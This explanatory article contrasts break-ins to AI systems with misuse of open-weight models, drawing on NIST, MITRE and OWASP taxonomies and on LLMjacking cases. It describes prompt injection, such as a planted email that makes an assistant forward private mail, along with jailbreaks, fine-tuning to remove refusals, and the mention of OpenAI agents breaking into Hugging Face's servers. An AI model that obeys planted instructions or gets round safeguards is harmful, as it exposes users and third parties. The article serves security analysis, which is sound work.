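# Breaking into AI systems and misusing open-weight language models: how the threats differ

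## What model weights, hosting and safeguards are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, which may be an answer, an essay or working code. Some companies run their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish theirs for anyone to download. Either way, the model can produce material that helps someone commit fraud, attack computers or build weapons, so most developers add safeguards, or measures against harmful use.

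People use "hacking AI" to describe almost any hostile act involving an AI model, including both break-ins and misuse. In a break-in, the actor gains access to an account or file without permission, for example by logging in with a stolen password or copying a company's secret model from its servers. Misuse means using a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose, though the actor may lawfully access or possess it. Examples include coaxing forbidden answers out of a service from one's own paid account and altering a downloaded model until it stops refusing requests. Who can notice or stop these acts depends largely on whose computer runs the model and who holds its weights.

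### Weights

Weights are the numbers that determine what a model outputs. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and a large model has billions of them. Weights are set by training rather than written by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

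When training ends, the developer can save the resulting numbers, called weights, as a file. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, reads off the next piece of text and repeats. The program that does this is small compared with the weights, and for published models it is also public. Running the model doesn't require the training data, the chip cluster or the original engineers. The file contains the model's grammar, factual knowledge, programming skill and tendency to refuse certain requests.

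Running a model requires a machine with enough memory to hold the file. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that this requires at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, it needs 810 gigabytes and eleven chips, or twelve for the longest inputs it accepts. A small version of a DeepSeek model, with 8 billion weights, could run on a personal computer. These are prices and models of early 2025, and users can also rent the chips by the hour. Even buying twelve chips costs well under one per cent of what it costs to develop a leading model.

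The developer decides who gets the weights. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. The release usually includes the code to run the model, but an open-source release in the strict sense also includes the training code and data, under a licence that puts few limits on use. A model can be both hosted and open-weight, since a cloud company may host it for customers while other people run the same weights at home.

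### One request, two computers

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to explain how a piece of malicious software works. The request reaches the provider's servers with a login or an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying account, which the provider uses for the account check. Many requests come through other companies' products, so OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recommends that those companies attach a scrambled code to each request to identify the user. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off the whole company.

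The input filter then reads the request and rates its risk. It is a separate program, usually another trained model called a classifier. Microsoft says the default filter on its Foundry platform grades text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and filters anything that reaches medium severity. Malicious software is not among those categories, so the programmer's question could well pass. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk and has concentrated on suspicious biology and chemistry. It may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and if the checks fail, the user sees no answer.

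The model then computes a reply from the user's question and the provider's standing instructions, called the "system prompt". The reply may be a refusal if training has made refusal the likely response to such a question. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder option. When a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the model's answer.

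Real systems do not always follow this sequence neatly. Anthropic's older design had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares it with newer designs in which a single classifier assesses the question and answer together, which helps when neither looks harmful alone. Anthropic's production version starts with a light check on the model's internal computations, then uses heavier classifiers as a second stage.

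The last step is logging. By default, OpenAI keeps records of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. It keeps them longer when needed to comply with the law or prevent harm, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Logs help a provider detect misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. Anthropic, for example, summarises individual exchanges and searches the summaries for suspicious patterns across an account. Providers can then sanction the customer. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning, then cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

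Now the programmer downloads an open-weight model, loads it on a computer at home and types the same question.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The provider identifies the account and can block it | Vanishes |
| Input filter | The provider's classifier screens the question | Vanishes, unless the user installs a filter |
| Model | Computes an answer or a refusal | Remains, with whatever refusals training put into the weights |
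| Output filter | The provider's classifier screens the answer | Vanishes, unless the user installs a filter |
| Log | The provider keeps a record for a time | Vanishes; any record stays with the user |

Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and these are useful to a business that wants to serve its customers safely. But a user who has the model can trivially switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

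The refusals in an open-weight model's weights remain after download until someone bypasses or removes them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone", but this is true only of the provider's filters and account bans.

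The missing steps are also part of the appeal of open-weight models. Users can keep confidential data on their own machines, and no outside filter can mistake legitimate work for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing models. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked the company's investigators when they tried to analyze the attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

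### Trained safeguards and surrounding safeguards

The two computers differ because safeguards sit in two places. Trained safeguards are in the weights, since the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Surrounding safeguards are those the provider puts around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra was released, lists trained refusals and two kinds of surrounding safeguards: system-wide classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusers.

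A trained safeguard is stored in the model's weights, so it protects a downloaded copy as well as a hosted one. But training makes refusals likely, not certain. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use requests designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still got through. The tests don't measure how often the training fails in ordinary use, but these failures explain why OpenAI wants classifiers to back up the refusals.

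Safeguards around the model are easier to change. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a research prototype for small language models, keeps its rules for admitting questions and releasing answers in a configuration file that the operator controls. The operator can tighten a rule or swap in a different model without retraining anything. This control is also a weakness on a home computer, where the operator is the person the rules are meant to restrain.

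Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. The weights shift a little with each example, but they already encode language and general knowledge, so fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than the original training. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. Large models still require a lot of memory. According to figures from Solaiman and colleagues, fine-tuning every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes, eight times what it takes to load the model at one byte per weight, though methods that train only a small set of numbers need much less. Developers use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove those refusals. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards accidentally. Tse,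 Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point to research in which harmless, commonly used datasets had this effect. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but that training runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can check it.

### What computer security protects

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. A thief who copies a closed model's weights violates it, and so does an intruder who reads customers' prompts. Integrity means that nobody alters data or programs without permission. An intruder who changes the weights on a provider's server violates it. Availability means that the system works when its rightful users need it. An attacker who floods a service with requests can make it slow or unusable, and a thief who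 uses up a customer's monthly allowance can keep that customer from using it.

Misuse fits this scheme badly. When a customer gets a hosted model to explain something forbidden, no secret file has leaked, the weights are unchanged and the service is still running. Someone who retrains a downloaded model has altered only their own copy. Any harm falls on third parties, so some published classifications of attacks on AI add a category for misuse.

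To compare such cases, security specialists write down a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they start with, what they want, and where a defender can stop them. For example, someone with modest skills and little money might want help writing malicious software. If they start with a paid account, the provider can stop them at the account check, at either filter, through the model's refusals, or afterwards by using the logs. If they start with a downloaded model, only the refusals remain. The developer can act only before release, by choosing the training data, testing the model and deciding whether to publish it. After that, defence falls mostly to the people whose computers the software would attack.

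The risk also depends on the attacker's resources. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Almost anyone can use a model small enough to run on a laptop, but it can do less for an attacker.

### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling a download

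A provider that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Had that model shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file but, as Bengio and colleagues note of open-weight models in general, could not have guaranteed that people with the old file would switch to it.

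Hosting a model also lets its developer monitor how people use it. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could do this because the requests passed through its own servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded weights, they can copy, modify, host and share them, and the developer can neither see nor influence what they do.

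Withdrawing an open-weight model is only partly effective. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete the model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A determined user can still look for a copy that someone else has saved or uploaded again. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

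## How breaking in and misuse are told apart

A phishing email poses as a message from a bank, an employer or some other trusted sender in order to get passwords or money out of the reader. A fraudster who wants a language model to write one can get hold of a model in several ways. Some of them involve breaking into something and some don't, yet the finished email may be the same word for word. Four questions about how the fraudster reached the model separate the cases:

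1. Did the actor have permission for the access?
2. Which control did the actor defeat: an access control, a use policy or none?
3. What left the operator's hands: computing time, outputs, weights or nothing?
4. Who can still intervene?

The operator is the company that runs the model for its customers or, if nobody else runs it, the company that developed it.

Whether someone has broken in depends on whether they had permission to access the system, whatever their purpose. An employee who writes phishing emails with the company's API key is misusing it, because they had permission to use the key, though not for phishing. A student who copies a stranger's key to do homework has broken in, even though the homework harms nobody. Legal definitions of permission don't always match the everyday one.

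Access controls, such as passwords, API keys and file server permissions, limit who can get into a system, while a use policy governs what people may do once they are inside. Providers write the policy into their terms of service and enforce part of it with refusals and filters, but it prohibits some uses that the software doesn't block. If a fraudster asks for a courteous reminder about an unpaid invoice, the model will probably write it, because nothing in the request looks wrong. The fraudster has broken a rule against fraud without defeating any technical safeguard.

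Who can still intervene depends largely on what has left the operator's control. A provider can close a fraudster's account to cut off computing time and new outputs, although the fraudster keeps the emails already written. Closing the account does not stop the fraudster from using weights they already hold.

### Five routes to one phishing email

| Route to the model | Permission for the access? | Control defeated | What left the operator's hands | Who can still intervene |
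|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's stolen API key | No | Access control, then use policy | Computing time and outputs, at the key owner's expense | The provider, and the key's owner, who can cancel it |
| Stolen weights of a closed model | No | Access control | The weights | Police, perhaps; the developer cannot reach the copy |
| The fraudster's own valid account | Yes | Use policy | Outputs, and computing time that the fraudster pays for | The provider |
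| A rival model that the fraudster trained on a hosted model's answers (distillation) | Yes, for the account | Use policy, if the terms forbid such training | Outputs in bulk | The provider, but only while the fraudster is collecting answers |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Yes | None, or at most a licence term | Nothing beyond what the developer had published | Nobody at the developer |

A fraudster using a stolen key looks much like one using their own account to the provider. Their requests pass through the same filters, and the same monitoring may detect them. Banning the account would stop a fraudster who owns it, but if the key was stolen, the ban punishes the customer it was stolen from.

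Stolen weights and downloaded weights also look alike once they are on the fraudster's machine, where no provider's filters apply. They differ in how the fraudster got them. A developer can prevent theft with better computer security, whereas a download is the intended result of publishing the model.

Distillation is the hardest route to classify. The fraudster had permission to ask the questions and paid for the answers, and the resulting weights were never a file on the provider's servers. The wrong, if any, is using the answers to train a competing model after agreeing not to. Someone who distils their own model breaks no rule. Routes can also combine. For example, if someone collects the answers with a stolen key, that is a break-in too.

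In all five cases the email still has to reach a person. Mail filters, banks and suspicious recipients can stop the fraud without knowing which model wrote the message.

### Misuse as a fourth objective

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on AI. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. Three of the objectives, availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, follow the traditional properties of computer security, with privacy in place of confidentiality. For generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images), it adds "misuse enablement", in which someone sets out to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner" on how people may use it. Its example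 is a restriction that keeps the system from producing outputs that could harm others.

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement by whether someone gets round a technical restriction, such as a system prompt or safety training, regardless of how harmful the result is. Tricking a chatbot into writing a rude poem therefore counts if the owner had trained the model to decline. The courteous invoice reminder doesn't count, although it may cost somebody their savings. They chose this definition because the methods of getting round a restriction are much the same whatever the developer wants to prevent, so engineers can classify the methods without agreeing on a list of forbidden uses.

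Besides objectives, the scheme lists capabilities, meaning what the attacker can control. They include query access, the ability to send requests to a model, and model control, the ability to change its parameters, either through a provider's fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use model control to remove refusals "fine-tuning circumvention", and their diagram of attacks connects it to misuse. The fraudster can therefore misuse a model through query access, by rewording requests from a valid account, or through model control, by retraining a downloaded model.

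The scheme handles the others less well. A fraudster with a stolen key and one with a valid account both have query access, and the scheme has no way to record that only one of them had permission. This is because adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning systems, and stealing a password does not exploit that. The scheme classes stolen weights as a privacy compromise because weights count as restricted information. Model extraction, in which the attacker infers parts of a model from its answers, falls in the same category.

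The word "owner" is also a problem when someone downloads a model and runs it on a home computer. That person is in practice the system's owner, but the restrictions in the weights come from a developer who has no further part in running it. Taken literally, the definition would describe the owner as circumventing their own restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues clearly intend to include this case, since they name open weights as a source of model control, but they do so by treating the developer's intentions as binding on every copy.

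### What 191 reported cases consisted of

A classification doesn't show how often each kind of case occurs. To find out, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 for *Generative AI Misuse*. They used a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and also searched manually. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases, covering images, audio and video as well as text.

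They use "misuse" for everything in the collection, including attacks on AI systems themselves, and divide it into two kinds of tactics. Some exploit what a model can do, such as imitating a voice or writing a thousand fake reviews. Others compromise the system by attacking a vulnerability in it. Nearly nine in ten cases were of the first kind. Impersonating real people was the most common tactic, and in one case fraudsters used AI to pose as several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got $25 million. The aim was to influence public opinion in 27% of cases, to make money from products or services in 21%, and to commit scams and fraud in 18%.

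Marchal and colleagues found that people mainly used easily accessible capabilities that require minimal technical expertise, for purposes such as forgery and impersonation that are much older than generative AI. Some cases didn't even break a provider's rules. Political campaigns, for instance, used generated images and articles to flatter their candidates without disclosing that AI had produced them. No controls were defeated in these cases, and better access control or stronger refusals would have made no difference.

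Press reports are a skewed sample because a faked video of a politician is more likely to make news than a quiet jailbreak. Marchal and colleagues warn that the true number of attacks on deployed systems may be higher than they could document. Their categories also don't include using a stolen key, so the study cannot show how common that was. The data end in March 2024, when models were much weaker. The study is good evidence that publicly reported misuse in that period rarely needed a sophisticated attack, but it doesn't reliably show how often anyone broke in.

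### Altering one's own copy

Marchal and colleagues list some tactics under compromise that nobody would ordinarily call breaking in, including jailbreaking and "model diversion", which means repurposing a model, often an open one, in a way its developers didn't envision. Their examples of model diversion include FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offers uncensored answers, and a group of scientists who trained BERT, an openly available language model, on text from the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers don't reach.

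There is a case for this, because Marchal and colleagues classify cases by what the actor exploited, and a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model, whose developer trained it to refuse but did not fully succeed. An engineer who has to repair such weaknesses would want them on one list, whether a paying customer or an intruder exploits them. Repurposing an open model also defeats what its developer designed it to do, so Marchal and colleagues file it under "model integrity".

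Retraining a downloaded model doesn't violate integrity in the usual security sense, though. The person retraining it has permission to change the file, unless a licence forbids it. The developer's own copy stays the same, and no one else's system gains a flaw. Jailbreaking a hosted model comes a little closer because it acts on someone else's machine, but the provider gave the user access and the weights don't change. Both are misuse by the four questions when someone does them for a harmful purpose, and the dark-web experiment may not be misuse at all.

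The counts that Marchal and colleagues give for each tactic show how much the choice affects the findings. A case could involve several tactics, and the table contains 249 entries, of which 30, or 12%, are compromises. Reclassifying the four entries for jailbreaking and the two for model diversion leaves 24 compromises, just under 10%. Some of the 11 entries for prompt injection should probably be reclassified too, since the example they give is a user who got ChatGPT to list problematic websites by claiming to want to avoid them. Reclassifying all 11 would leave 13 compromises, about 5%. The main finding holds under each of these counts and gets stronger as the number of compromises falls.

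The effect is larger for the real-world attacks. Of the 30 compromise entries, 28 came from research demonstrations or tests. The other two came from actual use. One was FreedomGPT, and the other was a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures before posting them, to spoil any model trained on them without permission. The tool can damage somebody else's model, but only after the developer has collected the pictures. Neither case involved anyone entering a system without permission, so although the study has a category called compromise, it documents no real-world break-in.

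### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The user who asked for websites to avoid was jailbreaking, which means wording or arranging requests so that a model gives outputs its safeguards should prevent. In jailbreaking, the user is the adversary. In prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads so that it acts against the user, who may never learn what happened.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's question and any web page it has opened as one stream of text. There is no reliable way to mark the page as something to read but not obey. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a flaw known for decades in which a database runs commands that a visitor has typed into a form.

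Suppose someone uses an AI assistant that can read and send their email. An attacker sends them a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model reads the message and may follow the instruction. If it does, no password check fails, because the assistant has the user's permission to send email, but the attacker receives private messages they had no permission to read. This is a break-in, even though the attacker never logged in and the user's request was innocent. Vassilev and colleagues describe a further step in which the planted text also makes the assistant send the same message to all the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

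The phishing fraudster could use this method without having a model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of an attacker who posts a forum message instructing language models to send their users to a phishing site. When someone asks an AI tool to summarise the discussion, the tool directs that person to the attacker's page. The recommendation comes from the victim's own AI tool, which the victim has more reason to trust than an email from a stranger.

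The two attacks need different defences. A provider can log a jailbreaker's requests, require proof of identity and close the account. None of that helps against injection, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one. The measures Vassilev and colleagues list against injection include filtering instructions out of third-party material and dividing the work among several models with different permissions, so that a model that reads strangers' emails cannot also send any. They add that current measures don't fully protect against either attack, and that designers may do better to assume some injections will succeed and to limit the damage.

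Published definitions disagree on whether jailbreaking is distinct from prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, treats jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection", according to FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025), which quotes its definition. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* acknowledges that people often use the two terms interchangeably. IBM regards them as different techniques. Marchal and colleagues distinguish them by the attack's aim, which is usually to steer the answer to one query in injection and to remove the safeguards altogether in jailbreaking.

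Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by who carries them out. A direct attack comes from the system's main user, and a jailbreak is a direct attack on the restrictions on outputs. An indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the main user. Direct attacks also include "direct prompt injection", in which the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. Such an attack can go further than a jailbreak. For example, a customer might talk a shop's chatbot into running commands on the shop's database and so read other customers' orders. The customer is the adversary, as in a jailbreak, but this is a break-in because the customer gained access to data without permission. Identifying the adversary shows whom to watch, but whether an attack is a break-in depends on what the adversary gained access to.

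### How MITRE and OWASP draw the line

Security teams also use *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date and last revised in July 2026. It follows the stages of an intrusion, from scouting the target through getting in and moving around to stealing or damaging something, and lists the techniques attackers use at each stage. It covers more of the phishing fraudster's routes than the other schemes do. It has entries for finding carelessly stored credentials, stealing a model, acquiring a public one and phishing with a language model. MITRE notes that someone who has stolen a model has unlimited use of it without paying.

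The catalogue covers so much that it mixes lawful and unlawful steps. It lists downloading a public model as a technique because attackers do it, though many thousands of other people do too. Its "AI Model Access" stage ranges from using a public API to getting into the system that houses the model. An analyst can use the catalogue to reconstruct what an attacker did and in what order, but has to add whether the attacker had permission at each step.

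MITRE groups more under jailbreaking than Marchal and colleagues, who kept it separate from model diversion. Its entry "LLM Jailbreak" covers both clever prompts and changes to the weights, the latter in open-source models as well as models an attacker has gained full access to. A customer who gets around a hosted chatbot's safeguards with a prompt, a thief who retrains stolen weights and a hobbyist who alters a download would all come under this heading. Anyone reading a figure for "jailbroken" models therefore has to find out whether it counts hosted models that gave one bad answer, which the provider can correct the next day, or public model files with the refusals removed, which people go on copying.

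MITRE explains the purpose of a jailbreak with three terms from conventional intrusions: "defense evasion", "privilege escalation" and "command and control". Defense evasion here means getting past the model's own guardrails, which anyone who jailbreaks a model does. Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions, as when an attacker tricks a company's AI agent into using tools that ordinary users cannot reach. Command and control means sending orders to systems the attacker has already compromised, in this case through the agent. The last two terms don't fit the hobbyist, who already has every permission on their own computer and has not compromised anyone else's.

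OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models does not include people who download a model and use it to harm others. The 2026 edition starts with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (AI systems having too much freedom to act). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the other seven are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which applications store text for searching) and improper output handling. OWASP (2026) writes for developers, software architects and security teams, who are protecting their own applications. A stranger's altered model affects them only through attacks from outside, such as well-written phishing emails.

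The ranking also doesn't reflect the number of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third edition running, despite relatively few recorded cases. Consistent with this, MITRE labels direct injection, where the attacker is the user, as "Realized", but indirect injection through planted material only as "Demonstrated". However, the low count may partly reflect how hard indirect attacks are to notice, since a victim who never sees the planted instruction is unlikely to report it.

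## Using hosted models with stolen credentials or through exposed servers

Security researchers call the use of hosted models with stolen credentials "LLMjacking". LLM stands for large language model, and the word is modeled on "cryptojacking", in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. First a credential leaks, perhaps because a programmer leaves an API key in published code or an intruder finds one on a badly maintained server. Someone then tests which models the credential gives access to, and either uses them or sells access to others. The provider bills the account holder for each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word.

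### The first documented case

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written in May 2024 for Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term, described the first documented case. The intruders got in through a flaw, catalogued in 2021, in an outdated copy of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They found credentials there for the victim's cloud account and used them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Sysdig also recovered a script that could check credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

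The testing attracted little attention because the models never had to generate a response. The thieves sent a deliberately faulty request, and the type of error returned showed whether the account could use the model. They also checked whether the account was recording prompts. Amazon's general activity log records that someone used a model but not what they asked, and the owner has to turn on the log that includes prompts separately.

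The script also referred to a reverse proxy, a server that sits between users and a pool of accounts. It forwards each user's request with a stolen key that the user never sees. Sysdig inferred that the thieves meant to sell access, but it did not document a sale.

The best-known figure from this case is a possible cost of $46,080 a day. Sysdig calculated it from Claude 2's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in one of Amazon's geographical regions, and Sysdig multiplied it by four regions. The calculation assumes that the thieves use the whole allowance around the clock, unnoticed. Sysdig now calls it a modelled worst case, and nobody received such a bill. A thief who used the whole allowance would also lock the owner out of the models.

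In September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated the cost at more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. It also had better evidence of actual use. Sysdig had counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. A customer who checks the bill once a month would find out far too late. The thieves had also become bolder. They tried to enable models that the account's owner had never used, and some turned off prompt logging instead of avoiding accounts that had it.

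Most people using stolen access weren't after anything dangerous. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined were for role-playing. One user was a student at a Russian university who needed help with a project on a chatbot for timetables and grades, and who probably couldn't get lawful access because of sanctions. But Sysdig could read prompts only where the thieves had left recording on, so the sample leaves out the more careful ones, who may have had more to hide.

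### Storm-2139

A provider's safeguards still apply to a stolen account, so thieves who want forbidden material must get past those safeguards as well as the login. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, that got past both. Its members used other companies' AI services as well as the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

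Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools that made the abuse possible, and the providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The users generated images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

The network broke into the services with customers' credentials that its members had scraped from public sources. The members then altered what the services would do and gave buyers detailed instructions for misusing them to produce material that the safeguards should have blocked.

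The break-in and the misuse hurt different people. The account holders lost money and computing time, while the images harmed the celebrities, who may never have had an account with any AI company. Cancelling the keys would have protected the account holders until the network found more. Stronger filters would have protected the celebrities from images made on these services, but the network could have kept selling access for permitted uses at the account holders' expense.

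Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order allowed it to seize a website the network depended on. When the court unsealed the papers in January, members of the network began to blame one another, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

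All of this comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff. It says the seizure effectively disrupted the group, but gives no figures for the network's activity before and after. One email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but that number is hard to rely on because several such emails came from suspected members trying to shift the blame.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

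A year later, Cohen and Fogel (2026) found a more open trade. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes what they call the first LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace to be traced to a named operator, though the name is only an online alias. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do, logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

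The operation had three parts. A network of automated programs scanned the internet for AI servers that anyone could reach. Computers linked to the marketplace then tested the servers, usually two to eight hours after the scan, to find out which models they ran and how good the answers were. Finally, the marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. A buyer needed no technical skill and might not have known the access was stolen.

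Attackers didn't need a stolen password for many of the targets. These included test servers that a company had accidentally left open to the internet, and customer-service chatbots with no login and no limit on requests. If a shop pays a provider for each answer from such a chatbot, an outsider can use it at the shop's expense.

The 35,000 sessions were attempts against decoys, so they don't measure the size of the trade, and Cohen and Fogel give no number of victims, buyers or sales. Some of the sessions probably had nothing to do with the marketplace. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to files, databases and other software. Those attackers seemed to be looking for a way into company networks, which is worth more than free use of a model.

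Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, a later Sysdig article with the same short title as Brucato's, argues that the campaign confirms that LLMjacking has become an industry. However, the article's account of the marketplace repeats Pillar's findings, so it isn't an independent observation. Some separate support comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which, according to Business Standard (2026), found that "cost harvesting", or driving up a victim's AI bill, was the most common technique it saw over the past year in MITRE's category for damage to the victim. This ranking within one category doesn't show how many companies lost money or how much they lost.

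### Private servers with public models

An outsider who sends requests to someone else's model server without permission is breaking in, even if the model is open-weight and the outsider could have downloaded it lawfully. The requests use the owner's electricity and computing time, and the outsider may also reach private files if the owner has connected any to the server.

Many of these servers run Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change one setting to use the model from another machine, but this can also open the server to the whole internet, and Ollama doesn't require a password in either case.

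*Silent Brothers*, published by the security company SentinelOne in January 2026, counted 175,108 different Ollama servers reachable from the internet in 130 countries over 293 days. It used data from Censys, which scans the internet for reachable computers. An attacker could use fewer servers than that on a given day, since 36% of them appeared in the data only once. About 23,000 were there persistently, and these 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Almost half of all the servers had models that were listed as able to use tools, such as running code or calling other software. An intruder on one of those might be able to do much more than generate text for free.

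According to the Reuters report that Newsmax carried, the researchers could see the system prompts in roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, such as fraud, harassment, the theft of personal data or, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. That is just under 2% of all the models observed, but the true share could be higher or lower because nobody knows whether the hidden prompts resemble the visible ones.

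A system prompt normally comes from whoever set up the server, so a harmful one suggests misuse by the owner rather than a break-in by a stranger. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, which were probably also the owners' choice. The scans show that a server was reachable and how someone had configured it, but not who sent it requests, what the model answered or whether anyone was harmed. SentinelOne also couldn't always tell whose server it was. Depending on the method, it couldn't classify between 16% and 19% of the servers even by type of network.

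Better evidence of intruders comes from servers that researchers were watching. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who found an open Ollama server in June 2026 and used its model to decide what an automated hacking tool should try at each stage. The tool scanned a target, matched its software to known flaws, wrote attacks and searched captured files for passwords. It ran for about eight and a half hours on the first day and returned two days later with additions its developer had made since.

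The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read them. They repeatedly described the model's task as an authorised security test, which Clark interprets as a way to keep the model cooperative. The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models that an Ollama server doesn't offer, so the developer had apparently switched from a paid service to a free one. Another was a version of Llama with its refusals removed.

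Every target was on a private practice network, and Clark says the tool may have a legitimate purpose, but the developer used somebody else's server to build it. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three other operators used the lab's decoy servers to run hacking tools between March and May 2026.

Clark found no software flaw behind the June intrusion. The server had no password, so the intruder defeated no access control. Leaving a server open by mistake still doesn't give strangers permission to use it, just as an unlocked office isn't open to the public. The objection that nobody "broke into" anything is stronger for a chatbot that a company has deliberately put on its website. Visitors have permission to ask it about their orders, but the company may never have said whether they can also use it to write an essay.

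### Outsiders with access to Claude Mythos Preview

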